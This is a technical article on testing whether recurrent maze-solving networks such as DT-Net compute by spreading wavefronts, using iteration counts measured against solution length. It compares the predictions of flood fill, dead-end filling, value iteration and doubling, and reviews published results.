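# Do iterations grow with path length? Testing for wavefront computation in maze-solving and Sokoban networks

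## The prediction: information that moves square by square needs more steps for longer paths

A recurrent convolutional network is a neural network that processes a picture or grid by applying the same small block of layers repeatedly. An ordinary image network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own learned weights, so it does the same amount of computation on every input. The user of a recurrent network can run its block ten times or ten thousand. Researchers have trained recurrent convolutional networks to solve mazes and to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and some of them solve harder puzzles if they run for longer. It is less clear why running longer helps. One natural guess is that information about the start or the goal spreads through the open squares like a wave, some distance further with each repetition. If so, longer routes should take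 more repetitions, which researchers can check by counting the repetitions.

People want such a test because a network that searches or plans internally may pursue goals its training did not intend, and behaviour is far easier to measure than internal mechanism. For example, *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) concluded that maze solvers are not immune to goal misgeneralization, in which a network does well in training but has learned something other than the intended task.

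### How far information can travel

The network's input is a picture of the maze, with black walls, white open squares and a different colour each for the start and goal. A convolutional layer with a 3×3 filter computes new numbers for each position from that position and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. A change at one square can therefore affect the layer's output only at that square and its neighbours. After two layers the change can affect the output up to two squares away, and after *n* layers, up to *n* squares away.

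One application of the repeated block is an *iteration*. If the block contains *r* such layers, *T* iterations amount to *rT* layers, and information can cover a distance *d* of at most

*d* ≤ *rT*

squares. Here *d* is the straight-line distance, taken as the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets, since a diagonal step costs no more than a sideways one. The part of the input that can influence a given output square, its *receptive field*, is a window 2*rT* + 1 squares wide. Layers before and after the repeated block add a small constant.

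Walls do not affect this limit. The convolutional filter processes wall squares the same way as open ones, so information can cross a wall in a layer or two. The maze solver in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) instead exchanges messages only between adjacent open squares, so walls do block information. Its number of rounds has to grow with the length of the route whatever the network has learned, so that growth would not be evidence about what it learned. A convolutional network can pass information through walls, so if its iteration count still grows with the length of the winding route, that is evidence about the computation it learned in training.

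In real maze solvers, information moves less than one square per layer. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) introduced the mazes that much of this research uses. Each maze square is drawn as 2×2 pixels, so a 3×3 layer can move information at most one pixel, or half a square. DT-Net, a maze solver from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022), was trained on 9×9 mazes and has five layers per iteration. (The paper reports 10,004 layers for 2,000 iterations, which leaves four outside the repeated block.) Information in DT-Net can therefore move at most five pixels, or two and a half squares, per iteration.

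Additional layers help even when the whole maze is already within a network's reach, so something in the task takes sequential steps. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calculates that eight 3×3 layers give a receptive field covering a whole 9×9 maze, yet accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers. Eight is a little generous, because a window 17 pixels wide covers such a maze only from near its middle, and a corner square needs about 16 layers before the opposite corner can affect it. But the paper also tested filters with gaps between their sampling points, which widen the window without adding layers. Recurrent networks with these filters still improved from 75% of small mazes solved at 8 layers to 95% at 20.

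### Flood fill on a serpentine maze

Flood fill is a simple computation that moves information square by square. It begins with only the start square flooded. At every step, it floods each open square that has a flooded neighbour above, below, left or right. The boundary between flooded and dry squares is the *wavefront*. Flood fill is a parallel version of breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for shortest paths. The textbook version examines one visited square at a time. In *A hybrid biological neural network model for solving problems in cognitive planning*, Powell, Winkel and colleagues (2022) simulated waves of activity in a sheet of model neurons and pointed out that a travelling wave examines the entire boundary in a single step. When they blocked some of the neurons to make a maze, the wave went round the blocked neurons.

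The 9×9 maze below has five open rows joined by single gaps at alternating ends. S marks the start, G the goal and # a wall.

```
S........
########.
.........
.########
.........
########.
.........
.########
........G
```

The flood starts at S and fills the top row in 8 steps. Step 9 takes it through the opening, and step 10 to the right-hand end of the next open row. It then runs back to the left and takes until step 18 to reach the square two below S. The middle row fills from left to right between steps 20 and 28, the fourth open row from right to left between steps 30 and 38, and the bottom row from step 40. The wavefront reaches G at step 48, which is the solution length (five rows of 8 moves plus four descents of 2). The straight-line distance from corner to corner is 8.

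In any maze, the arrival time at each square equals its distance from the source along open squares. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) includes this relation in a theorem about fronts in networks with local connections. It also gives the counterpart, that a fixed number of local rounds cannot be enough to determine whether two places are connected beyond the radius those rounds cover.

In most mazes the water also fills every dead end, so the route still has to be picked out from the flooded squares. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) showed that a convolutional network can both flood the maze and extract the route, by setting the weights of one by hand. The network keeps one grid that records which squares have flooded and another that counts how long ago each one did. To recover the route, it starts at a square known to be on the route and repeatedly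 adds the neighbour that flooded one step earlier. On the serpentine, a single flood from S would take 48 steps to reach the other end, and tracing the route back would take another 48. The network instead floods from both ends at once, so the two floods would meet in the middle after 24 steps and the route would grow outward from there for another 24, which halves the total.

### From a wave to an iteration count

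Suppose a trained network does something of this sort, and its wavefront advances *v* squares along the open route per iteration. For a maze with solution length *L*,

iterations needed ≈ *c* + *L*/*v*

where *c* is a constant for whatever the network does before the wave sets off and after it arrives. Plotted against solution length, the count is a straight line with slope 1/*v*, the inverse of the wave's speed. A wave at one square per iteration needs about 48 iterations for the serpentine, and one at two squares per iteration about 24. The slope has this simple reading only if a single sweep settles the answer. A return sweep at the same speed would double it.

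In DT-Net, a pixel in one corner of a 9×9 maze can influence the opposite corner within three iterations. But a wave that stays on open pixels and moves one pixel per layer would need between 15 and 20 iterations to get through the serpentine, depending on how tightly it takes the corners.

If a network finds routes by spreading a wave through open squares, the number of iterations it needs grows linearly with solution length. A count that stays flat while routes get much longer is therefore strong evidence against a wave. Linear growth is weaker evidence for one, because other computations can show it too. For example, dead-end filling, which solves a maze by repeatedly blocking open squares that have only one open neighbour, also takes more rounds when a maze has longer dead ends. DT-Net may use this method, since Knutson and colleagues found that its output agreed with dead-end filling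 on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes.

The closest thing to a general version of the diagnostic comes from work on sequences. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained looped transformers, which repeat one block of the layers used in language models, to multiply long strings of permutations and give the running product at every position. They recorded the iteration at which each answer settled and measured how this scaled with string length. They interpret a constant count as a sign of a shortcut, logarithmic growth as a sign of a parallel scheme that combines partial results, and linear growth as a sign of serial computation. But they make claims about mechanism only for models in which they also altered the internal state at chosen positions and iterations and found that the damage spread at the expected speed.

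In one set of runs, Zhang and colleagues also found that models given *n* iterations for a string of *n* symbols during training advanced 1.00 positions per iteration, while models given only *n*/4 advanced 4.00. Both speeds were just enough to cover the string in the iterations allowed. If mazes behave similarly, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, the slope reflects how many iterations the network had in training more than which algorithm it uses. DT-Net trained with at most 30 iterations, too few for a wave moving one square per iteration to finish the serpentine. The wave would have needed to move at least 1.6 squares per iteration, ignoring overheads.

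### Counting the iterations a maze needs

The output layers can turn the network's internal grid into an answer after any iteration, so an experimenter can score the answer every time. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) uses the strictest score, which counts a maze as solved only if the output matches the correct path exactly. In one run it illustrates, the output is correct at iterations 7 and 8 but loses a few pixels at iteration 9. Here, "iterations needed" therefore means the first iteration from which the answer stays correct through the last iteration run, rather than the first iteration with a correct answer. Extra iterations can even undo most of a network's correct answers. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports looped transformers, trained on a sequence task, that were right on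 every test input at iteration 32 but on only 22% of them at iteration 64.

Whole-answer scoring is also brittle on large mazes. Bansal and colleagues ran their solver on a hundred 201×201 mazes, and 26 counted as failures, 20 of them with a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. Under the strict rule, these mazes have no iteration count.

An alternative is to plot the share of a set of mazes solved after each iteration and record the iteration at which it reaches a threshold such as 99%. This method tolerates occasional failures, but it gives no count for a network that never reaches 99%. A high threshold also mostly reflects the slowest mazes, so the result depends on how many very long routes the set contains.

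The most detailed measure tracks individual pixels. Zhou and colleagues ran the released DT-Net for 120 iterations and recorded the last iteration at which each pixel's prediction changed. On the serpentine, this would give a map of arrival times, which should rise steadily along the corridor if the network computes by a wave. However, a pixel can settle on a wrong answer, and its answer can also settle slightly before the computation behind it is finished. When Zhou and colleagues froze the network's internal state at each pixel as soon as that pixel's answer had settled, the network solved none of 32 small mazes, but it solved all 32 when they waited four more iterations before freezing.

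Waiting for the network's internal state to stop changing is less reliable than any of these. Knutson and colleagues found mazes on which DT-Net's internal state switches between two patterns indefinitely even though its answer is correct, so the wait would never end.

### Vary the route, keep the size

Whatever the measure, the experimenter has to choose what to vary. Knutson and colleagues observe that earlier studies of these maze solvers changed the test mazes by size only. Larger mazes do have longer routes. They also have longer dead ends, more open squares and a greater straight-line distance between corners, and each of these could raise the iteration count without any wave. The per-pixel figures from Zhou and colleagues show the difficulty. DT-Net's pixels settled after 6.2 iterations on average in 9×9 mazes and after 19.7 in 33×33 mazes, about three times as many. That fits a wave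 along the route. It fits a signal that ignores walls just as well, because the corner-to-corner distance goes up fourfold, from 8 squares to 32. (The larger figure is rough in any case, since the network was still solving additional 33×33 mazes when the run ended.)

Holding the size fixed removes most of this ambiguity. In the serpentine, the openings in the fourth and eighth rows are on the left. Moving one to the right end shortens the route from 48 moves to 32, and moving both shortens it to 16.

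| Openings moved to the right | Solution length | Straight-line distance | Open squares | Iterations for a wave at one square per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the serpentine) | 48 | 8 | 49 | about 48 |
| One | 32 | 8 | 49 | about 32 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 49 | about 16 |

If straight-line reach limits a network, it should need the same number of iterations for all three mazes. Dead ends are harder to control, because the shorter routes leave whole rows as blind corridors. An experimenter could also do without special mazes and sort ordinary mazes of one size by route length, since they have routes of many lengths.

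## How many iterations each maze-solving algorithm should need

Maze-solving methods other than flood fill respond to different features of the maze, so each needs its own prediction. A *round* is one step in which every square reads its neighbours once and updates itself. A network iteration contains several layers and may carry out several rounds, so how a count changes from maze to maze is more useful than its absolute size. The mazes considered here have no loops, so each has exactly one route from start to goal, of length *L*.

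### Floods and value sweeps

The flood-fill counts for the serpentine also apply to any other route. A single flood with tracing takes about 2*L* rounds, and floods from both ends take about *L*.

An algorithm can also mark the route without tracing it. *Geometric Algorithms for Digitized Pictures on a Mesh-Connected Computer* (Miller and Stout, 1985) uses a check that can run at each square independently. A square lies on a shortest route if its distance from the start plus its distance from the goal equals the distance between start and goal. A square in a dead end fails because the walk in and back out adds to the sum. On the serpentine, two simultaneous floods that count their steps would supply both distances within 48 rounds. The start-to-goal distance then has to spread from the two corners to every other square, which takes at most 8 rounds because it can pass through walls. That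 makes about 56 rounds, compared with 96 for a single flood with tracing at the same wave speed.

Value iteration, a method from reinforcement learning, calculates how good each position is. In a maze where each move subtracts 1, the goal keeps the value 0 and every other square starts at minus infinity. In each sweep, every other open square takes the best value among its neighbours, minus 1. Squares next to the goal get −1 in the first sweep, squares two moves away get −2 in the second, and the start, *L* moves away, gets its correct value of −*L* after *L* sweeps. The values spread like a flood from the goal that also records distance. *Value iteration networks* build this method into their layers. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) describes each sweep as a convolution, which computes a value for every possible move, followed by a maximum over the moves.

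Experiments with these networks roughly fit the prediction. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024), a modified network's success rate on 25×25 mazes with routes of 130 to 230 moves improved by 69% when its depth increased from 60 sweeps to 300. If each sweep moves values one square, 60 sweeps are too few to cover any of these routes, while 300 are enough for all of them. But the ordinary version failed on nearly everything at depths above 150, so enough sweeps do not guarantee success. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024), the best depth was 600 for mazes of size 35 and 5,000 for mazes of size 100. Those appear to be the largest depths tried at each size, so the results do not show where additional sweeps stop helping.

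### Dead-end filling

Each round of dead-end filling shortens every dead end by one square. Where a side branch forks, the junction stays open until both arms are filled. A side branch therefore takes as many rounds to fill as there are moves from the route to the branch's deepest square, and the deepest side branch determines how many rounds the maze needs. The length of the route has no effect. An unbranched corridor like the serpentine takes no rounds.

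Moving the serpentine's openings, as in the earlier table, affects the two methods differently. Each moved opening turns two rows into dead ends of 8 squares. Dead-end filling therefore goes from 0 rounds to 8 when the first opening moves and stays at 8 when the second does, while a flood needs fewer rounds each time because the route gets shorter.

A larger contrast needs no change to the walls, only to the positions of the start and goal:

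```
...S....G
########.
.........
.########
.........
########.
.........
.########
.........
```

The route is now 5 moves long. The corridor beyond the goal is a dead end of 40 squares, and a stub of 3 squares lies to the left of the start. A flood reaches the goal in 5 rounds. Dead-end filling begins at the far end of the corridor, in the bottom right-hand corner, and needs 40 rounds to get back to the goal.

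In a maze of fixed size, a longer route leaves less room for deep dead ends. A 9×9 maze of this kind, with no loops and no sealed-off areas, has 49 open squares. A route of *L* moves occupies *L* + 1 of them, so no dead end can be deeper than 48 − *L*. Among mazes of the same size, a flood needs more iterations as *L* increases, while the most that dead-end filling could need decreases. Comparing mazes of different sizes doesn't show this contrast.

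The 5-move maze gives another reason to time the answer rather than the internal state. Value iteration gives the start its correct value after 5 sweeps, but values further down the corridor keep changing until sweep 40. Anyone who waited for all activity to stop would count 40 iterations for both value iteration and dead-end filling.

### Doubling

Reach can grow much faster if squares can read from far away. Suppose each square in a corridor stores the address of the next square along. In every round, it replaces that address with the one stored at the square it points to. Its reach doubles each round, from 1 square to 64 after six rounds, which is more than enough for the serpentine. A route a thousand times longer would take about ten more rounds.

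The lookup is the difficult step because it may need data from anywhere in the maze. In *Connected Components Algorithms for Mesh-Connected Parallel Computers*, Goddard, Kumar and Prins find the connected parts of a graph with *n* vertices in a number of steps proportional to log *n*, on an idealized machine whose processors share one memory. Without shared memory, the data has to be passed between processors. In *Parallel Algorithms for Regular Architectures*, Miller and Stout (1996) use a doubling scheme on a grid of processors where only neighbours communicate, and each doubling takes time proportional to the side length of the region in use.

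The same obstacle applies to a convolutional network but not to a transformer, because attention lets any position read from any other within a single layer. Logarithmic growth is therefore a realistic possibility for looped transformers, as Zhang and colleagues assumed in their work on permutations, but much less so for convolutional maze solvers.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives the number of rounds for three mazes with the same size and the same number of open squares.

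| Algorithm | What sets the count | Serpentine (48-move route, no dead ends) | Both openings moved (16-move route, 8-square dead ends) | Start and goal moved (5-move route, 40-square dead end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from the start, until it reaches the goal | *L* | 48 | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with the route traced back | 2*L* | 96 | 32 | 10 |
| Floods from both ends, until they meet | *L*/2 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
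| Value iteration, until the start's value is correct | *L* | 48 | 16 | 5 |
| Dead-end filling | deepest side branch | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Doubling, with long-range access | log₂ *L* | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Iteration counts can easily distinguish dead-end filling from the floods, but they cannot distinguish a flood from value iteration, because both send a front through the open squares at a steady speed. Telling those two apart requires checking whether the network stores a mark or a distance for the squares the front has passed.

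### Local layers do not force the count to follow the route

These predictions would be less interesting if a network of local layers inevitably slowed down on long routes. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists worked out what is possible on grids where each processor holds one pixel and exchanges data only with its neighbours. Information needs a number of steps proportional to *n* to cross an *n*×*n* grid, so no method that depends on the whole picture can be faster. But routes can be far longer than the side. A serpentine route on a grid with an odd side *n* has (*n* − 1)(*n* + 3)/2 moves, which is 48 for *n* = 9 and 5,200 for *n* = 101. Miller and Stout point out that simple spreading takes time proportional to *n*² on serpentines and spirals.

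A local rule from 1972 does better on a related problem, counting the separate open areas in a picture. Levialdi published it in *On shrinking binary picture patterns*, and Beyer independently found a similar rule. In the version that Miller and Stout present, each square's update depends on its current state and three neighbours, which are the squares to its left, below it, and diagonally between those two. An open square becomes blocked if all three neighbours are blocked. A blocked square becomes open if its left and lower neighbours are both open. All other squares stay the same. Levialdi proved that this never splits an area or joins two areas together (squares that touch at a corner count as connected).

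The algorithm is fast because each round clears at least one diagonal of the grid. On the first diagonal from the bottom left-hand corner that contains an open square, every open square becomes blocked and no blocked square can open, because nothing to the left of the diagonal or below it is open. A 9×9 grid has 17 diagonals, so an area of any shape shrinks to a single square after at most 16 rounds and vanishes in the next. The serpentine takes no more rounds than a solid block. *Fast parallel shrinking to residues* (Hall, 1999) gives a later rule that needs only about half as many rounds as the picture has rows and columns combined, or about 9 here.

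Counting areas does not solve a maze. If someone blocked the serpentine's corridor, the count would rise from one to two, but shrinking erases the corridor. According to Miller and Stout, Nassimi and Sahni (1980) were the first to prove that a grid of processors can label every square with the area it belongs to in time proportional to *n*. Two squares are connected exactly when their labels match. Miller and Stout's 1985 paper showed that the grid can also compute distances along open squares and mark a shortest route in time proportional to *n*.

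Their method measures parts of the route at the same time instead of walking it from end to end. If the serpentine is cut between its fourth and fifth rows, the upper part contains 19 moves, from the start to the opening in the fourth row, and the lower part contains 28, from the square below that opening to the goal. Processors can measure both parts at once, and adding the one move between them gives 19 + 1 + 28 = 48. The full algorithm divides the grid into quarters, then divides each quarter the same way until the blocks are tiny. For each block it keeps a table of the distances between squares on the block's border, and it merges the tables of four neighbouring blocks into the table for the larger block they form. A block of side *k* has about 4*k* border squares, so its table has about 16*k*² entries, a fixed number for each of its *k*² processors. Merging takes time proportional to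 *k*, which doubles at each stage, so the total time is proportional to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + *n*, which is less than 2*n*. A second phase works back down through the blocks to find the distances inside them.

Communication between neighbours therefore does not require more iterations for longer paths. If a network does need more iterations for longer paths in mazes of the same size, the increase comes from the method it learned.

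The theorem gives little reason to be surprised by such growth, because it concerns large grids and its algorithm has heavy overheads. Each processor does the work of 64 when the tables merge, so on a 9×9 maze plain flooding would probably finish first. The processors can also sort data, route messages and store their own coordinates. Miller and Stout contrast them with simpler grids whose cells have a fixed number of states, and remark that repeating local operations gives an optimal solution only for isolated problems, including connectivity. A network is unlikely to learn a scheme for merging distance tables through training. Dead-end filling is a more plausible alternative to flooding, since it is just as simple and local and its iteration count does not track the length of the route.

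### A calibration case: pixels connected to the edge

Iteration counts from trained networks are easier to interpret when the task's wave solution is fully known, as it is for the task in Larsen and Druckmann (2022), *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections*. The images have 15×15 pixels, each on or off. The network has to label every on-pixel that connects to the edge of the image through other on-pixels, moving up, down, left or right. About 16% of pixels connect to the edge, and another 8% are distractors, which are on but cut off from it.

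The known solution, *tag propagation*, is a flood that starts from all the on-pixels at the edge at once and tags each pixel it reaches. Larsen and Druckmann worked out by hand the weights that make a recurrent network do this. Each pixel has one unit, with a value of +1 if tagged and −1 if not. The unit adds up its four neighbours' values times a weight *w*, the pixel's own input (+1 for on, −1 for off) times a weight *α*, and a constant *b*, and it becomes tagged if the sum is positive. Away from the edge, the weights have to satisfy three conditions:

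- *b* − 2*w* + *α* > 0, so that an on-pixel with one tagged neighbour becomes tagged;
- *b* − 4*w* + *α* < 0, so that an on-pixel with no tagged neighbours does not;
- *b* + 4*w* − *α* < 0, so that an off-pixel never does.

For example, *w* = 1, *α* = 4 and *b* = −0.5 give sums of 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

Larsen and Druckmann measured path length by running tag propagation and counting the steps until nothing changed, so the number of steps an image needs in this network equals its path length exactly. Their data is spread evenly over path lengths from 1 to 25. After 5 steps, tag propagation still missed 63.5% of the connected pixels, and after 30 steps it missed 0.13%. The averages they report for mixed time limits imply about 82% after 2 steps and 34% after 10. It never labeled a distractor as connected. A wave stopped early can therefore be recognized by its errors, since it misses distant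 pixels but never adds false ones.

Trained networks learned this solution only under certain conditions. Larsen and Druckmann trained 50 networks at each of a range of fixed depths, up to 30 layers, and kept the best at each depth. In one group, all layers shared the same connection weights and each unit received input from every other unit. These networks could have represented tag propagation, but they learned a compromise that mislabelled 17% to 25% of distractors. When the researchers restricted each unit's connections to nearby pixels, networks with 25 or 30 layers became as accurate as tag propagation. With 10 or 15 layers, even the restricted networks learned something else. They identified more of the distant pixels than a wave could have reached in that many layers, but they made errors on distractors. The switch to the more accurate solution came at around 20 layers, not far below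 the longest common path length of 25.

The number of iterations allowed in training can therefore determine whether a network learns a wave at all, not just how fast the wave moves, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues. DT-Net's training limit does not rule out a wave, because one could get through the serpentine in fewer than 30 iterations.

A network of fixed depth can also do well on this task. Larsen and Druckmann trained a U-Net, an image-segmentation network that shrinks the picture, processes it at low resolution and enlarges it again. Theirs had 13 convolutional layers and shrank a 16×16 image to 4×4. It mislabelled 0.0024% of pixels on ordinary test images, so trained networks do not need more steps for longer paths either. On 1,024 images with paths of 30 to 50, longer than those in training, its error rose to 0.43%, while tag propagation made no errors in 50 steps. The U-Net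 also used 126 times as many units.

Larsen and Druckmann also had networks mark every square that an animal could reach within a set number of moves. A network trained to do this for 10 steps also worked when run for 12, with 0.0015% error. This task required a speed of one square per step. The training examples for maze solvers show only the finished route, so they don't specify a speed.

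## Networks trained on small mazes and run longer on large ones

Much of the evidence about running maze solvers for longer comes from three papers that a group at the University of Maryland published in 2021 and 2022. The group was testing whether a network could learn a method on small puzzles that still works on large ones, not looking for waves, so it mostly reported how many puzzles a network solved after a given number of iterations. Those figures still put limits on how fast information moves, and some side experiments measure its spread directly.

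### Adding layers without changing the mazes

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* tested each network on mazes of the size it had trained on. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated 60,000 mazes at each of three sizes, 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13, and kept 10,000 of each size for testing. Their generator starts with walls around every cell. It moves at random to an unvisited neighbouring cell, removes the wall in between, and backtracks whenever it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours. The mazes have no loops because the generator removes a wall only when it moves to an unvisited cell.

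The networks had between 8 and 44 layers. Some repeated one block of four layers, and others had separate weights for every layer. At each depth the two kinds solved almost the same share of mazes, so the benefit of depth came from applying more layers in sequence, whether or not they shared weights. At any depth, the networks did best on 9×9 mazes and worst on 13×13 mazes.

A larger receptive field explains only part of the benefit of adding layers. By the paper's calculation, the receptive field of 12 ordinary layers covers a whole 13×13 maze, but accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers, as it did on the smaller mazes. In the control runs on 9×9 mazes, which used dilated filters to enlarge the receptive field, recurrent networks solved 90% of mazes at 12 layers and about 95% at both 16 and 20, so accuracy had nearly levelled off by 16 layers.

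These results do not show how long a single network takes on a long route, because each depth used a separately trained network. A network with 12 layers may have learned a different method from one with 44, as happened when Larsen and Druckmann varied depth in their edge-connection task. The next experiment kept the network the same and changed only how long it ran.

### Five more iterations

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 10,000 mazes of size 13×13. The networks had one layer, then a four-layer block that repeated at each iteration, then three more layers, so a network running 20 iterations was 84 layers deep. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations and over 70% when run for 25. On new 9×9 mazes, extra iterations lowered accuracy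 by a few tenths of a percentage point.

The jump from half to over 70% of mazes solved between 20 and 25 iterations is what a wave confined to open pixels would produce. At one pixel per layer, it would cover about 42 moves of a route in 20 iterations and 52 in 25, and a route in a 13×13 maze can be up to 96 moves long. A larger receptive field cannot explain the jump, because information needs only about 24 layers to get from one corner of the maze to the opposite one, and the networks already had 84 at 20 iterations. The evidence would be much stronger if the mazes solved between iterations 20 and 25 had routes of roughly 42 to 52 moves, but the paper reports only the totals.

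At 36 layers (8 iterations), recurrent networks with ordinary filters solved 23% of the 13×13 mazes, while those whose filters had gaps solved 50%. This improvement is consistent with a wave that moves further in each iteration, but also with any other method in which information takes time to travel between squares.

The paper shows the output after every iteration for some mazes. In one example, from a network trained with six iterations, the output at iteration 4 contains two routes leading away from one endpoint. Over the next three iterations, the network's confidence rises for the correct route and falls for the other squares, until the output matches the solution at iteration 7. The network therefore produces candidate routes early and then eliminates some of them, rather than simply drawing the route square by square from one end to the other.

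### Overthinking

Running a network for more iterations can lower its accuracy, an effect Bansal and colleagues named *overthinking*. They retrained the 2021 design with 30 iterations and ran it on 13×13 mazes, where accuracy peaked at 86% around iteration 40 and then fell. The same design solved none of the 59×59 mazes.

Overthinking makes iteration counts hard to interpret. Suppose a wave moves one square per iteration and the network's internal state becomes unreliable around iteration 60. The network would solve mazes with routes of up to 60 moves and fail on the rest. Its accuracy would peak near iteration 60 even if the test set contained routes of 200 moves, so the peak would reflect when the state becomes unreliable rather than how many iterations the mazes need.

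The breakdown would also distort a plot of iterations against solution length. If the network breaks down earlier on some mazes than on others, the long routes it does solve will tend to be those it solved quickly. Leaving out the failures would then make the line too flat, and a network that does compute a wavefront could appear to need almost the same number of iterations whatever the route length.

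Zhou and colleagues distinguish two causes of a late wrong answer: the network never computed the right answer, or it computed it and then lost it. An accuracy curve can't show which happened on an individual maze, but outputs saved after every iteration can. If the answer was right at iteration 40 and wrong at iteration 100, the maze still has a usable first arrival time, though it has no count under the rule that the answer must stay correct.

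### Recall and progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent overthinking. The first concerns what the network can see. In the 2021 design the maze enters once, at the first layer, and from then on the repeated block works only on its own previous output. If the internal state loses track of a wall, nothing can restore it. In the new design, *recall* gives the block a fresh copy of the maze at every iteration. If *φ* is the internal state, *x* the maze and *r* the repeated block, then

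- without recall, *φ*ₜ = *r*(*φ*ₜ₋₁);
- with recall, *φ*ₜ = *r*(*φ*ₜ₋₁, *x*).

An additional layer combines the maze with the internal state, which is why DT-Net has five layers per iteration instead of four.

The second change is a training method, *progressive loss*. For each batch of training mazes, with a maximum of 30 iterations, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random number *n* from 0 to 29, and then a random number *k* from 1 to 30 − *n*.
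2. Run the network for *n* iterations. The training procedure will not try to improve these iterations.
3. Continue from the resulting state for *k* more iterations, and measure the error in the answer.
4. Separately, run the network from the beginning for all 30 iterations and measure that error too.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − *α*) times the error from step 4 plus *α* times the error from step 3.

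The constant *α* was 0.01 for mazes. The trained part of the run can begin and end at any iteration, so the network has to learn an update that improves the answer from whatever state it is in, and cannot rely on doing different things at iterations 5 and 20.

Progressive loss also rewards a network for having its answer ready before iteration 30, because the total *n* + *k* averages just under 23 iterations and is sometimes only a few.

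Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure matters. When Bansal and colleagues always set *n* to 0, accuracy on a long sequence task fell from 97% to 90%, so the untrained head start seemed to help. Zhou and colleagues adapted the procedure to looped transformers and compared it with a version that kept the random stopping points but trained all the iterations. Their adaptation learned the task in only one of three runs, and that network later lost most of its correct answers. All three networks trained with the comparison version learned the task and still got 97.9% of answers right at twice the training length. In transformers, at least, the random stopping points seem to provide the protection.

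### From 13×13 to 801×801

The table shows the highest accuracy that each version reached after training on 9×9 mazes, and the iteration at which it reached it.

| Version | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 86% at iteration 40 | 0% |
| No recall, progressive loss | 86% at iteration 38 | 0% |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 99.9% at iteration 94 | 83% at iteration 999 |
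| Recall, progressive loss (DT-Net) | 99.9% at iteration 70 | 97% at iteration 984 |

Recall was essential, and progressive loss raised accuracy further on the larger mazes. The averages exclude networks that did not reach 99% accuracy in training, including about one in five of the networks with recall.

The peaks in the last row are an unreliable measure of the growth rate. The peak moves from iteration 70 to iteration 984, a factor of 14, while the side of the maze grows by a factor of only 4.5. A signal travelling in a straight line could not explain that. But once DT-Net has solved nearly all the mazes, its accuracy curve is almost flat, so one or two mazes solved late determine where the peak falls. The two peaks for 59×59 mazes are also so close to iteration 1,000 that the runs probably stopped there.

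The average is more informative. DT-Net solved 13×13 mazes in 22.1 iterations on average, less than a third of the 70 it took to reach peak accuracy. Information could cross a maze of that size from corner to corner in 4 iterations. How far information can travel in a straight line therefore does not determine DT-Net's speed, and most of its iterations do something other than carry information straight across the maze.

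On a hundred 201×201 mazes, DT-Net solved 74% with about 2,000 iterations, and none of its failures had more than seven wrong pixels. Bansal and colleagues also show one 801×801 maze that it solved. The paper's main text gives 20,000 iterations for this run and the maze's caption gives 10,000, but both give 100,004 layers. With five layers per iteration and four outside the block, 100,004 layers correspond to 20,000 iterations, so the main text's figure must be correct.

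These figures are iteration budgets and give little indication of how many iterations the mazes needed. Since DT-Net can move information at most two and a half squares per iteration, a wave could cover up to 5,000 squares of route in 2,000 iterations and up to 50,000 in 20,000. Straight-line travel between opposite corners would take only about 80 iterations in the 201×201 mazes and 320 in the 801×801 maze. The budgets are large enough for a wave to follow a long winding route, but the network may have finished well before using all its iterations.

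### Speed along a string of bits

The same papers include a task, *prefix sum* (or running parity), in which speed is easier to calculate. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the output at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0. The last output depends on every bit in the string, so information from the first bit has to travel the full length.

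The networks for this task use filters three positions wide, which move information one position per layer. Information from the first bit of a 512-bit string has to travel 511 positions to reach the last, which takes at least 102 iterations with five layers per iteration and four outside the block. The networks with recall and progressive loss, trained on 32-bit strings, solved over 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, so they moved information at roughly half the maximum speed.

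Bansal and colleagues also tested 48-bit strings, and the two lengths together give an estimate of the slope.

| Training loss (both with recall) | Peak at 48 bits | Peak at 512 bits | Bits gained per extra iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | iteration 46 | iteration 466 | 1.1 |
| Progressive | iteration 26 | iteration 237 | 2.2 |

The string gets 10.7 times longer and the peak iterations increase by factors of 10.1 and 9.1, which is close to proportional. However, two points are not enough to show that the growth is linear, and the peak iterations are imprecise here too.

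The speeds match what training requires. With the ordinary loss, a network has 30 iterations to cover 32 bits, so it needs to cover 1.07 bits per iteration. Its measured speed is 1.1. With progressive loss, it often has to produce an answer in fewer iterations, and its speed doubles.

The 2021 networks had much tighter iteration limits and ran faster still. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some of them on 44-bit strings with 10 iterations, which gave them 44 layers to move information across 43 positions. These networks solved every 16-bit string after 4 iterations, where the minimum possible is 3.

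As in the looped transformers of Zhang and colleagues, the slope here says more about the training budget than about the method.

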